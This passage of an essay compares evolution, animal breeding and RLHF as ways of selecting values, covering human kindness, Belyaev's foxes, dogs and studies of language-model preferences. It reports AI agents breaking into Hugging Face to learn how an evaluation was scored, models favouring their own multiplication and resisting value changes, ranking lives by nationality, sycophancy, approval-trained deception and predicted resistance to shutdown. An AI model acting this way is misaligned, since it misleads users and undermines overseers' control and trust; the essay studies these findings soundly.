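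The third condition shows another way these experiments differ from evolution from nothing. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. With only ten runs, that could be chance, or Claude may tend to ask for more careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt. If so, the mutations are biased towards something people value, unlike random changes to a genome. Selection also changed only the agents' instructions, not the trained network, so an agent told to be silent still had all the dispositions of one told to check its work.

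## What evolution and breeding produced in humans and animals

Humans are the only species known to have asked whether its own values are good. Unlike language models, they didn't learn kindness from text written by another species. Their history is therefore the closest thing to a completed run of the experiment that Christiano and Kwa propose, although there has been only one run.

### Humans and reproductive fitness

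Most people don't try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, as they would if they wanted what selection rewarded. In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children each on average, and they now have a little over two. In many rich countries they have around 1.4, while a steady population needs about 2.1. At 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations fewer than 2% as many people would be born. People in these countries are some of the best-fed and healthiest who have ever lived, so hunger doesn't explain the low birth rates.

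Sperm donation is a starker example. A healthy man can father dozens of children this way for little more than the cost of travel, and a few donors have fathered over a hundred, yet hardly any men donate. A man with two children who fathered a hundred more would have 51 times as many offspring. By comparison, the gene variants that let adults digest milk, a famous case of recent human selection, gave their carriers an advantage of perhaps 5%.

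Soares imagines someone proposing to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible. A creature that cared only about fitness would be delighted, but most people would be appalled. Similarly, if your children could move their minds into computers and do without genes, you would probably still love them.

People also spend money and effort helping others when doing so does not help spread their own genes. They adopt unrelated children, buy malaria nets for families on other continents and pay to keep tigers from dying out.

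Some people reply that humans have stayed fairly close to what selection rewards. Most still want children, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have them. There are eight billion humans, and if their descendants settle other planets, no other animal will have done as well. This is a fair point about the desire for children, which has been a more durable proxy for fitness than the desire for sex. But the population grew largely because people wanted food and health and became good at getting them. Selection also depends on how well variants reproduce relative to one another, so a couple who stop at two children give up fitness even if their species is thriving.

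Selection is still acting on humans. If a wish for large families passes from parents to children, people who have it will become more common, and birth rates may recover. Reliable contraception has existed for only two or three generations, too short a time for much of this to have happened.

Humans mostly approve of how far their own wants have departed from fitness. Soares asks people to imagine being in evolution's position instead. If an AI cared about human welfare the way humans care about fitness, it might find its own equivalent of contraception, satisfying its desires without benefiting humans.

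### How kindness could spread

Biologists have several explanations for how kindness evolved, and each predicts that it has limits. The oldest is kin selection, which Hamilton's rule describes. Our ancestors couldn't test who their relatives were, so selection could only favour helping people who seemed like relatives, such as those they grew up with. Kin selection therefore predicts that people will help others less when the signs of kinship are weaker.

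A second explanation is reciprocity. If the giver loses *c* by helping and later gets back help worth *b* with probability *w*, the giver gains on average when *wb* > *c*. For example, if you lose 1 by sharing a meal, and a meal returned when you are hungry is worth 3, you gain on average if the chance of getting a meal back is above one in three. Helping a dying stranger or a traveller who will never return doesn't meet this condition.

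People also choose whom to hunt, trade and raise children with, and a generous person gets better partners. This rewards looking generous, even if the generosity is fake. But emotions are hard to fake for years in front of people who know you well, so the easiest way to look caring may be to actually care. That could be one reason why sociopaths haven't displaced everyone else. Partner choice predicts that people will be kinder when someone is watching, and kinder to those who could choose other partners.

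The fourth explanation is competition between groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, with 80 helpers in one and 20 in the other. A selfish person leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring on average, where *p* is the share of helpers in the group, and a helper leaves 0.2 fewer because helping takes effort.

| | Share of helpers at the start | Offspring | Share of helpers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with many helpers | 80% | 244 | 79% |
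| Group with few helpers | 20% | 136 | 18% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 380 | 57% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because groups with more helpers grow faster. This can't continue for long unless something keeps making the groups different, such as successful groups splitting up or driving out their neighbours. If helpers spread partly because their groups drive out neighbours, selection may favour both kindness to members and aggression towards everyone else.

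The philosopher Brian Skyrms emphasises that several of these explanations rely on assortativity, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. This often happens because relatives live close together and neighbours copy one another. Someone who lives between a cooperative village and a quarrelsome one can see which is doing better and imitate it. Cultural learning can therefore spread kindness in much the same way as genes do, and under similar conditions.

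| Explanation | Whom it favours helping | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives, and people who seem like relatives | Obvious outsiders |
| Reciprocity | People likely to return the favour | Anyone too weak or too distant to repay |
| Partner choice | Possible partners, and others when they are watching | Anyone with no choice of partner |
| Group competition | Members of one's own group | Rival groups |

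Tigers appear in the last column of every row. None of these explanations directly accounts for people who pay to protect tigers, so that concern probably comes from feelings that apply more widely than selection required. A crying child moves most adults, whoever its parents are. Moral argument, religion and stories can extend such a feeling to people and animals the adult will never meet. Most people are glad of this on reflection, but it gives them little reason to expect that a species with different feelings and stories would extend its concern in the same way.

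### Cruelty from the same history

The history that produced these sympathies also produced people who could stop feeling them toward some people. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, and many knew their victims. Slave traders shipped some 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, and plenty of the people who bought them were loving parents. These parents had a normal ability to care, but they thought of the people they had bought as property.

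People treat animals even worse. They kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after short lives in crowded sheds, and few people object strongly enough to stop eating them. People sympathize most with other humans, less with apes, even less with pigs and hardly at all with octopuses, which are clever but very unlike us. If humans handed power to an evolved species, they would be hoping for better treatment than they give animals.

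In an online discussion of human kindness, one participant guessed that between one person in ten and one in 100 million could be trusted to be kind to weaker beings. Another found even one in a thousand encouraging, because choosing the best of a thousand takes only 10 bits of selection. A breeder who keeps the best tenth of each generation applies about that much in three generations. But the breeder would have to recognise reliable kindness, and people are quite bad at predicting how someone will behave once they have power.

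### Whether human kindness was an accident

Soares argues that kindness depended on details of our ancestors' lives and brains, so other minds are unlikely to develop it. Kindness helped our ancestors mainly by making them trustworthy allies, but a creature could also be trustworthy because it has a long record of honesty or a mind that others can read. Two programs could also merge into one. Our ancestors had few such options, which may be why they came to care about each other.

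Even a species that came to care about others could do so differently from humans. It could differ in how much of another's goals it adopts, how long its patience lasts and which kinds of cheating make it angry. Humans know that power tends to corrupt their kindness, but an alien's kindness might fail under circumstances that have no effect on humans, so nobody would think to guard against them.

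Soares also suspects that empathy comes from a shortcut in the brain. People may understand others with the same machinery that represents their own minds, and if so, imagining someone's pain could easily cause something like pain. A mind that used separate machinery for itself and for others could predict our suffering perfectly without feeling anything in response.

Finally, kindness might not survive reflection. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to people it can see and indifferent to people it can't. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. Small differences in how a mind settles such conflicts could lead to very different results. Soares points out that a faint doubt may eventually reform a person who loudly enjoys mocking outsiders, so we can't tell from the strength of a feeling now whether it will last.

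Several people replied that this argument is about the wrong process. Evolution shaped the human genome, but each child's brain then learns its values over about twenty years, and most children grow up reasonably kind. Researchers could study that learning without rerunning evolution, just as the Wright brothers studied birds without breeding them. People born blind provide some evidence that the learning is robust. They never see a smile or a tearful face, which presumably trigger some of our inborn reactions, yet they seem to care about others as much as anyone does.

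If all that matters is how a brain learns to care, we would not need to recreate ancestral life, including the starvation and predation that led to such brains. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, is trying to identify the inborn drives behind human social feelings. He thinks copying them exactly into an AI would be a very bad plan, because they may only work in something with a human body that grows up slowly in a human family. He would rather understand them well enough to design something suited to an AI.

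The reply is weaker where Soares's argument concerns other species. People learn to be kind from adults who are already kind, in societies that punish cruelty to their own members. In the same way, they learn to be much less kind to chickens. A designer who copied the whole mechanism would get both results and would have to work out which part to change.

A creature that already values kindness, and judges itself partly by it, has a reason to protect that kindness when it reflects on its values. If it foresees that one way of resolving its inner conflicts would leave it indifferent to others, it can choose another. Soares is more worried about an earlier stage, when kindness is a collection of habits that the creature hasn't yet decided to keep.

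### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano thinks that Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident that an AI would have no kindness at all. He would count an AI as slightly kind if it spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving weaker creatures that already exist what they want. He argues that humans easily pass that test, since they would collectively spend more than a millionth of theirs. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

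Kindness this slight is almost no handicap, so selection would barely act against it. It could persist by chance in any mind with many different desires. AI training might also encourage it, because developers reward models for treating people well and train them on the writings of people who often do. Christiano grants, however, that our ancestors evolved their sympathies while their reasoning was limited, whereas developers may keep training an AI as it becomes very capable. If kindness were a handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

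Yudkowsky listed about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, including the need to trade favours and our poor memory for who owes what, and concluded that another species would be unlikely to have them all. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If ten independent influences of similar size add up to produce kindness, other species should have some of them, along with others that we lack. Relative to its average, the total would vary between species about a third as much as if it depended on a single influence. This argument requires the influences to add up, and if kindness instead needs all ten at once, Yudkowsky is right.

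Soares's main answer is that "giving creatures what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant people's wishes one at a time until they had wrecked themselves, as a teenager with unlimited power and a silly philosophy might. It might give a baby whatever the baby wanted and never let it grow up. Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be tempted to teach it friendship rather than help it towards its own goals.

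Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound harder than it is. Most people trying to help someone would stop and try something else if they saw that the person hated the help. They wouldn't need a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing the people they were helping. During the exchange, Soares moved some way towards the view that an AI might keep humans alive and change them to suit itself. He put the chance that an AI would care about existing creatures at no less than one in a thousand.

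Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection. He argued that a mind that thought about kindness for long enough might see no reason to favour creatures that happen to exist over better ones it could create. It might then replace us with something it found more deserving, and consider this kind. Christiano replied that if reflection on kindness led to this conclusion, it should do so in humans too, and he doesn't believe most people would reach it.

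Christiano's argument is about survival, so it is mainly relevant to whether humans could accept an AI as a successor over some stated alternative. A trillionth of the 10¹¹ galaxies in Bostrom's example would be a tenth of one galaxy, with billions of stars. For anyone alive at the time, that is vastly better than extinction. But by Christiano's own test for a good successor, what happens to the rest also matters, and an AI that is only slightly kind would decide that according to its other desires.

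### Judging our own values by our own values

Both sides rely on the observation that humans, the one reflective species we know of, turned out fairly kind. But humans made that judgment about themselves, and an outside judgment would be stronger evidence. Suppose kindness arises either in half of all evolved species or in one in a thousand, and you start out thinking these equally likely. Learning that a species is kind makes the first possibility 500 times as likely as the second. But if kind species always call their own values kind, and unkind species do so 90% of the time, then a species would call itself kind 95% of the time in the first case and about 90% in the second. Its self-description is therefore almost no evidence of how common kindness is.

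Christiano tries to avoid this problem by asking whether powerful machines will spare the species that builds them. Every such species has reason to ask this, whereas humans would ask whether other species love music only because they happen to love it themselves. Humans' reason for asking Christiano's question doesn't depend on their being good at sparing others, so their answer is evidence, though only from a single case.

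His reasoning about the question seems right, but answering it still requires an impartial judge. People treat nature reserves as evidence of human kindness and explain factory farms as a means to some other goal, but a pig might judge the two differently. The more a test depends on the human idea of kindness, the less we can learn about the scent-lovers from the fact that humans pass it, since the scent-lovers would presumably pass a test of their own. A better test would measure how a species treats creatures that can't resist or repay it, and humans have a mixed record on that.

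This means humans can't treat their approval of how they turned out as evidence that evolution tends to produce good results, though it doesn't oblige anyone to give up their values.

### Foxes bred for tameness

People have also done the selecting themselves. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to see whether selecting for tameness alone would reproduce the changes found in domestic animals. Lyudmila Trut, who joined the project at the start and led it after Belyaev died in 1985, describes its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

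Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. The team didn't train the foxes, and kept their contact with people short, so that any tameness would come from breeding. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team also let pups loose together to see whether they approached the person or another pup. The team repeated the tests every month until the pups were six or seven months old, then graded the pups. Those in the lowest grade fled or bit, those in the middle grade put up with stroking, and those in the highest wagged their tails and whined. In later years, the team typically let only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed.

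By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, so the team added a new top tameness grade, the "domesticated elite".

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The first figure comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* and the rest from Trut.

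The team also moved newborn pups and embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and concluded that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to people. That is enough for rapid change if breeders select strongly. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males and the top 20% of females are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than their generation. Their offspring should inherit about 35% of that advantage, a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After six generations at that rate, the average fox would be tamer than all but about one in 6,000 of the founders.

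The foxes' bodies changed along with their behaviour. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the selected pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the level of stress hormones in their blood was a little over half that of a comparison group, and by about the 30th generation it had halved again.

Researchers at Cornell University examined the brains of three tame foxes, three from a line bred for aggression and three wild ones. Infobae's *Científicos descubrieron diferencias en el cerebro de zorros mansos y agresivos* (2026) reports that the tame foxes had fewer of a type of neuron that promotes aggression in mice. Nine brains is a very small sample, and nobody has shown that these neurons promote aggression in foxes. But the finding suggests that breeding for friendliness may have worked partly by reducing the number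 of these neurons.

The same institute also bred an aggressive line from the same kind of fox, and those animals attack people. Selective breeding can therefore produce aggression as well as friendliness.

### The foxes' earlier history

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders of Belyaev's fox experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show Canadian farm foxes lying calmly in people's arms. Popular accounts often say that Belyaev turned wild animals into pets in ten generations, and even Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, describes the founders as in effect a wild population.

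Genetic evidence supports this history. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) examined maternally inherited DNA from 369 foxes in ten farm populations and found only North American lineages. Trut, a co-author, had already written in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

The criticism most weakens the claim that selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Patchy coats and late-rising ears had already appeared on the Canadian farms. In figures collected by Lord and colleagues, 12% of selected foxes had unpigmented patches, compared with 1% of unselected foxes, but late-rising ears occurred in 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. The populations were also small enough that chance alone could cause large differences. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some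 points about the foxes' origins but objects that Lord and colleagues set too strict a standard for what counts as a domestication trait.

The change in behaviour is undisputed, but it now looks less like the creation of something new, because some of the founders were already calm around people and breeding made that temperament nearly universal. Lord and colleagues mention a study in which dogs changed within three generations because the breeders began with nervous animals and selected for nervousness. When Belyaev's institute tried to domesticate wild river otters, only 8 of 50 contributed to the next generation, and the institute eventually abandoned the project. Engineers trying to breed kindness into simulated creatures would likewise do much better if some of them were kind to begin with.

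### Dogs and the costs of breeding

Dogs show the effects of a much longer association with people. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* says they descend from grey wolves that people domesticated at least 15,000 years ago. Nobody kept records, and Trut notes that researchers disagree about whether people set out to tame wolves or whether bolder wolves began living off human settlements. Probably both happened at different times. Either way, people would soon have killed or driven off a wolf that bit children.

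Kwa hopes to apply a similar amount of selection to simulated creatures. The hope is understandable, since many dogs seem to love their owners and few owners would want them to stop. But dogs also serve whatever purpose their breeders had. People bred some to guard sheep and distrust strangers, and others to fight each other to the death for an audience. Dogs are usually loyal to their own household, whether or not the people in it behave well.

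Breeding has also done dogs a good deal of harm. Buyers like the flat faces and large eyes of bulldogs and pugs, perhaps because these features make the dogs look like babies. Breeders selected for them, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe and overheat easily. Bulldog puppies have such large heads that many mothers need surgery to give birth. Breeders didn't want the dogs to suffer, but selecting for looks made the dogs' health worse because the two were linked. The dogs stayed affectionate, which may have made the problem easier for their owners to overlook.

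### Whether tameness is a value

Lord, Larson and Karlsson observe in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the one trait all domesticated animals share, because people won't call an animal domesticated without it. Researchers often define tameness by what an animal doesn't do. Most of the definitions collected in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* amount to less fear of people and less aggression towards them.

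An animal can become tame in that sense while its basic desires stay the same. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment in which researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of humans. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of each other, but they were just as eager to perch and bathe in dust. This kind of calmness is convenient for keepers, but it contains no aim for anyone to endorse.

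The elite foxes are a better candidate. They seek out people even when they could seek out other foxes, and several that escaped from the farm came back on their own. Trut says that foxes raised as pets form deep bonds with their owners. Their attachment to people looks like an evolved value, and most people could reflectively endorse it, because an animal that enjoys company it can't avoid is better off than one that dreads it.

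But an animal can want to be near someone without caring what happens to them. None of the tests measured whether a fox would give anything up for a person, or how it would treat a person weaker than itself. The breeders had selected for wanting human contact, and when Trut's team tested tame pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention.

It would also be odd to endorse tameness in a creature that could understand its own situation. Suppose the scent-lovers learned that their makers had bred them to crave human approval and had killed those that didn't. Korsgaard's example of virtue as a politicians' trick would apply directly to them. They might keep the craving or resent it, and their makers would have no good argument against the resentment. Concern that came from understanding humans would be more likely to survive the discovery.

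Tameness can serve the breeder's interests even where it helps the animal. Trut's team used to cover most of the experiment's expenses by selling the pelts of foxes it had culled from the breeding herd. When money ran short in the 1990s, the team also sold some foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders. Animal-rights campaigners were pressing those breeders to develop animals that didn't suffer stress in captivity. A fox that doesn't fear people probably has a better life on a fur farm than one that does, but it also makes the farm easier to defend.

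## AI systems selected for human approval

AI companies also select for behaviour that people like, on a much larger scale than the fox breeders did. A language model first learns to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the company trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Further training moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers then release some models and drop others, and users choose among those released.

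RLHF is only a partial test of whether humans could endorse evolved values, because it is not strictly selection and language models learn from human writing. But it shows what people get when they reward conduct they approve of, and rewarding such conduct is a step in plans like Kwa's.

### Competition or domestication

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AI. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because they differ, some spread more than others, and new ones copy features of successful old ones. Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and give them more and more freedom. Hendrycks expects those agents to deceive people, seek power and have few moral constraints. For example, a sales agent that lies whenever the customer can't check will close more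 deals than one that never lies, so more companies will copy it. Selection sometimes favours helping relatives or those who return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either will protect humans from far more capable AIs.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this argument switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including selection by breeders, but selfishness is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses who reproduces. Dog breeders, for example, rarely breed from dogs that bite people. Boudry and Friederich count AI as domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy, and they expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because companies borrow features from their rivals and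 redesign whole systems at once.

They acknowledge that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AIs for killing, just as some people bred dogs to fight. They also consider whether market competition might produce selfish AI that no single company wants. They answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. For example, legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

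These examples work because airline passengers want to arrive alive and crashes are widely reported. But a company that uses the lying sales agent profits from the lies, and its customers may never find out. Controlling reproduction isn't enough either. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every step of reproduction in their simulated market, and charging for tokens still produced agents that got most of their sums wrong.

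Another objection is that an AI might understand how people select it and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. That is a good reply if selection has to create selfishness gradually, but it is less reassuring if ordinary training could produce an unwanted goal in one step, which they say their argument doesn't rule out.

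They agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", copying itself without supervision and competing for computing time and money. After many generations, they would expect AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think people have underestimated this possibility. Their abstract, reposted by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment selects. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, quotes Müller's warning that evolving AI systems will be particularly hard to control.

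Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports the proposal by Müller and his co-authors to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but maintains that today's AI is fully domesticated. They object that people will only be able to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry agrees and adds that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. Breeding this way also produced some dogs that struggle to breathe.

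AI could also move gradually from one kind of selection to the other. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will, at least at first, decide which AIs get computing resources and so which lineages grow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations in which behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI's immediate reproduction but strengthens humans' capacity to support AI systems. Selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour in these populations, because it grows faster in the long run than either alone. But below a minimum "targeting accuracy", selection favours no alignment.

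A simpler example shows why the accuracy of people's judgments could matter. Suppose an aligned AI makes 90 copies of itself while a self-directed one makes 100, and people pay for 30 extra copies of any AI they judge to be aligned. If they judge correctly with probability *q*, the aligned AI ends up with 90 + 30*q* copies on average and the self-directed one with 100 + 30(1 − *q*). The aligned AI ends up with more copies only if *q* is above two-thirds. If people are right 60% of the time, the self-directed AI still spreads faster, even though people are trying to reward the aligned one.

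### What would count against each view

Heylighen also expects no struggle for dominance. He says an organism's values developed to serve its constant need to maintain itself, but a language model doesn't feed or repair itself, so it has only "acquired preferences". These come from human writing, which mostly condemns murder and theft. If a user asks how to maximise paperclip production, the model won't suggest using human flesh, because nothing people have written makes that a plausible next step.

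Training on human writing explains why chatbots usually talk like decent people. But human writing also contains propaganda, fraud and the plans of fictional villains, and a model that learns to predict this material can also imitate it. People also tend to express better values in writing than they act on. And companies now train models on long tasks that are scored at the end, which can teach a model behavior that no one has recommended in writing.

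All three views could turn out to be wrong, and different observations would count against each.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks: competition favours selfish AI | Over several generations of competing models, deception becomes rarer even where the buyer would profit from it |
| Boudry and Friederich: human selection domesticates AI | A trait such as resisting shutdown keeps increasing, although people control which models get copied and try to remove it |
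| Heylighen: language models lack drives of their own | Models protect themselves or gather resources in many settings where neither their instructions nor their task gives them a reason to |

Nobody has clearly made any of these observations. The closest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay called this functional self-preservation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That looks more like a product of training on scores than a drive to survive, so it is compatible with Heylighen's view. It is harder to reconcile with Boudry and Friederich's view, since no developer wanted agents that would attack another company to find out about a test.

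### Preferences measured in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to find out what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

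They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The model's probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If *x* is 1 unit better and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The largest had them in under 1% of the sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

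The researchers found some of the preferences shocking. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Many models moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied, and larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. But they were also generally more averse to gaining power by force.

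These preferences fail the test of sameness, and hardly anyone would reflectively endorse ranking lives by nationality. The preference for multiplying is also a difficulty for Heylighen's view, although a model could have learned it from human writing about children and legacies.

The ten-to-one rate may make the bias look stronger than it is. It comes from fitting a curve for each country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. If *a* is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that changing a life from American to Japanese affects the model's choice as much as multiplying the number of American lives by ten. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives might choose ten lives over one only 60% of the time. If it also chose a Japanese life over an American one 60% of the time, its rate would be ten to one, even though its bias would be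 much weaker than that rate suggests.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of people who deliberate about public questions. They had language models play people described in profiles from US census data, then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer as the simulated assembly did. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions, and its political bias visibly decreased.

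So training can change a model's answers to questions of this kind, which brings its values closer to those of whoever the answers are based on. But a simulated citizen may have opinions that no actual citizen holds, and nobody in the simulated assembly learned where the preferences came from or lived with their effects. A real assembly could reduce both problems.

### Whether the preferences amount to values

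Critics have focused on the requirement that models choose one option over another. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. When the researchers removed that option, the ranking of countries reappeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that when they could answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time.

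This doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. A person might say the same and still give only to victims in their own country, and RLHF strongly rewards models for saying it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various items. Those estimates concern someone else's preferences, but their inconsistency casts doubt on whether numbers from a language model describe one consistent set of preferences.

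A more direct test is whether a model will work harder for something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, with a utility function predicting 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

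| Change in the instructions | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its very best | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, instead of nothing | 40.5% |

The models did not reliably do better work for outcomes they preferred, although they clearly could when urged to. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor. But they did worse work for a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring what winning would lead to. On this evidence, the preferences are more like opinions than wants, since they didn't move the models to do more even for the lives they claimed to value most.

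*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and had them carry out the ones they chose. Most models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that led to the kind of essay they write when free to write anything, which is usually contemplative and often about memory or attention.

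A company has little obvious reason to train its product to avoid tedious work, since customers buy it to do that work. Wang and colleagues call such preferences "emergent" because training objectives don't easily explain them. They couldn't compare the models with versions from before RLHF, so the preference may come from human writing, since many people have complained about tedious work. On reflection, most people could endorse a dislike of tedious tasks such as alphabetising.

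### How approval produces flattery

If people like agreement and praise, selecting AI systems for human approval will favour sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Heylighen thinks this is why AI's usefulness to people makes it submissive, and worries about chatbots that encourage users' paranoid or suicidal thoughts.

A slight preference among raters can be enough to make a model flatter almost every time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a common mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the model's initial odds of flattering by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially flattered half the time would then do so about 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters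 preferred the frank answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun praising users' ideas however bad they were. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, a proxy whose error grows as selection gets stronger.

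Training models to win an audience's approval can encourage worse behavior than praise. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment by El and Zou (2025), who trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled. The audiences were language models, so real people might have been easier or harder to fool. As with Eicher's deceptive beliefs, deception increased even though the training didn't aim for it.

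Training a model to sound warmer may also make it less accurate, much as breeding bulldogs for their looks gave them breathing problems. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions, and they were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

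Newer models are less effusive, but Wang and colleagues think some of the sycophancy has just become less visible. They estimated how various features of a question affect a model's willingness to choose it. Like chess ratings, their scores can be converted into the chance that a model would choose a question with a given feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

| Feature of the question | Score | Chance of choosing it |
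|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of a harmful answer | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

All 20 models avoided unwelcome truths. If RLHF is the cause, training on approval taught models to avoid being frank even after developers had trained them not to flatter. But Wang and colleagues couldn't show that RLHF was the cause, because they didn't have earlier versions of the models. The models also labelled the questions themselves, so they may simply have been avoiding questions that are hard to answer well.

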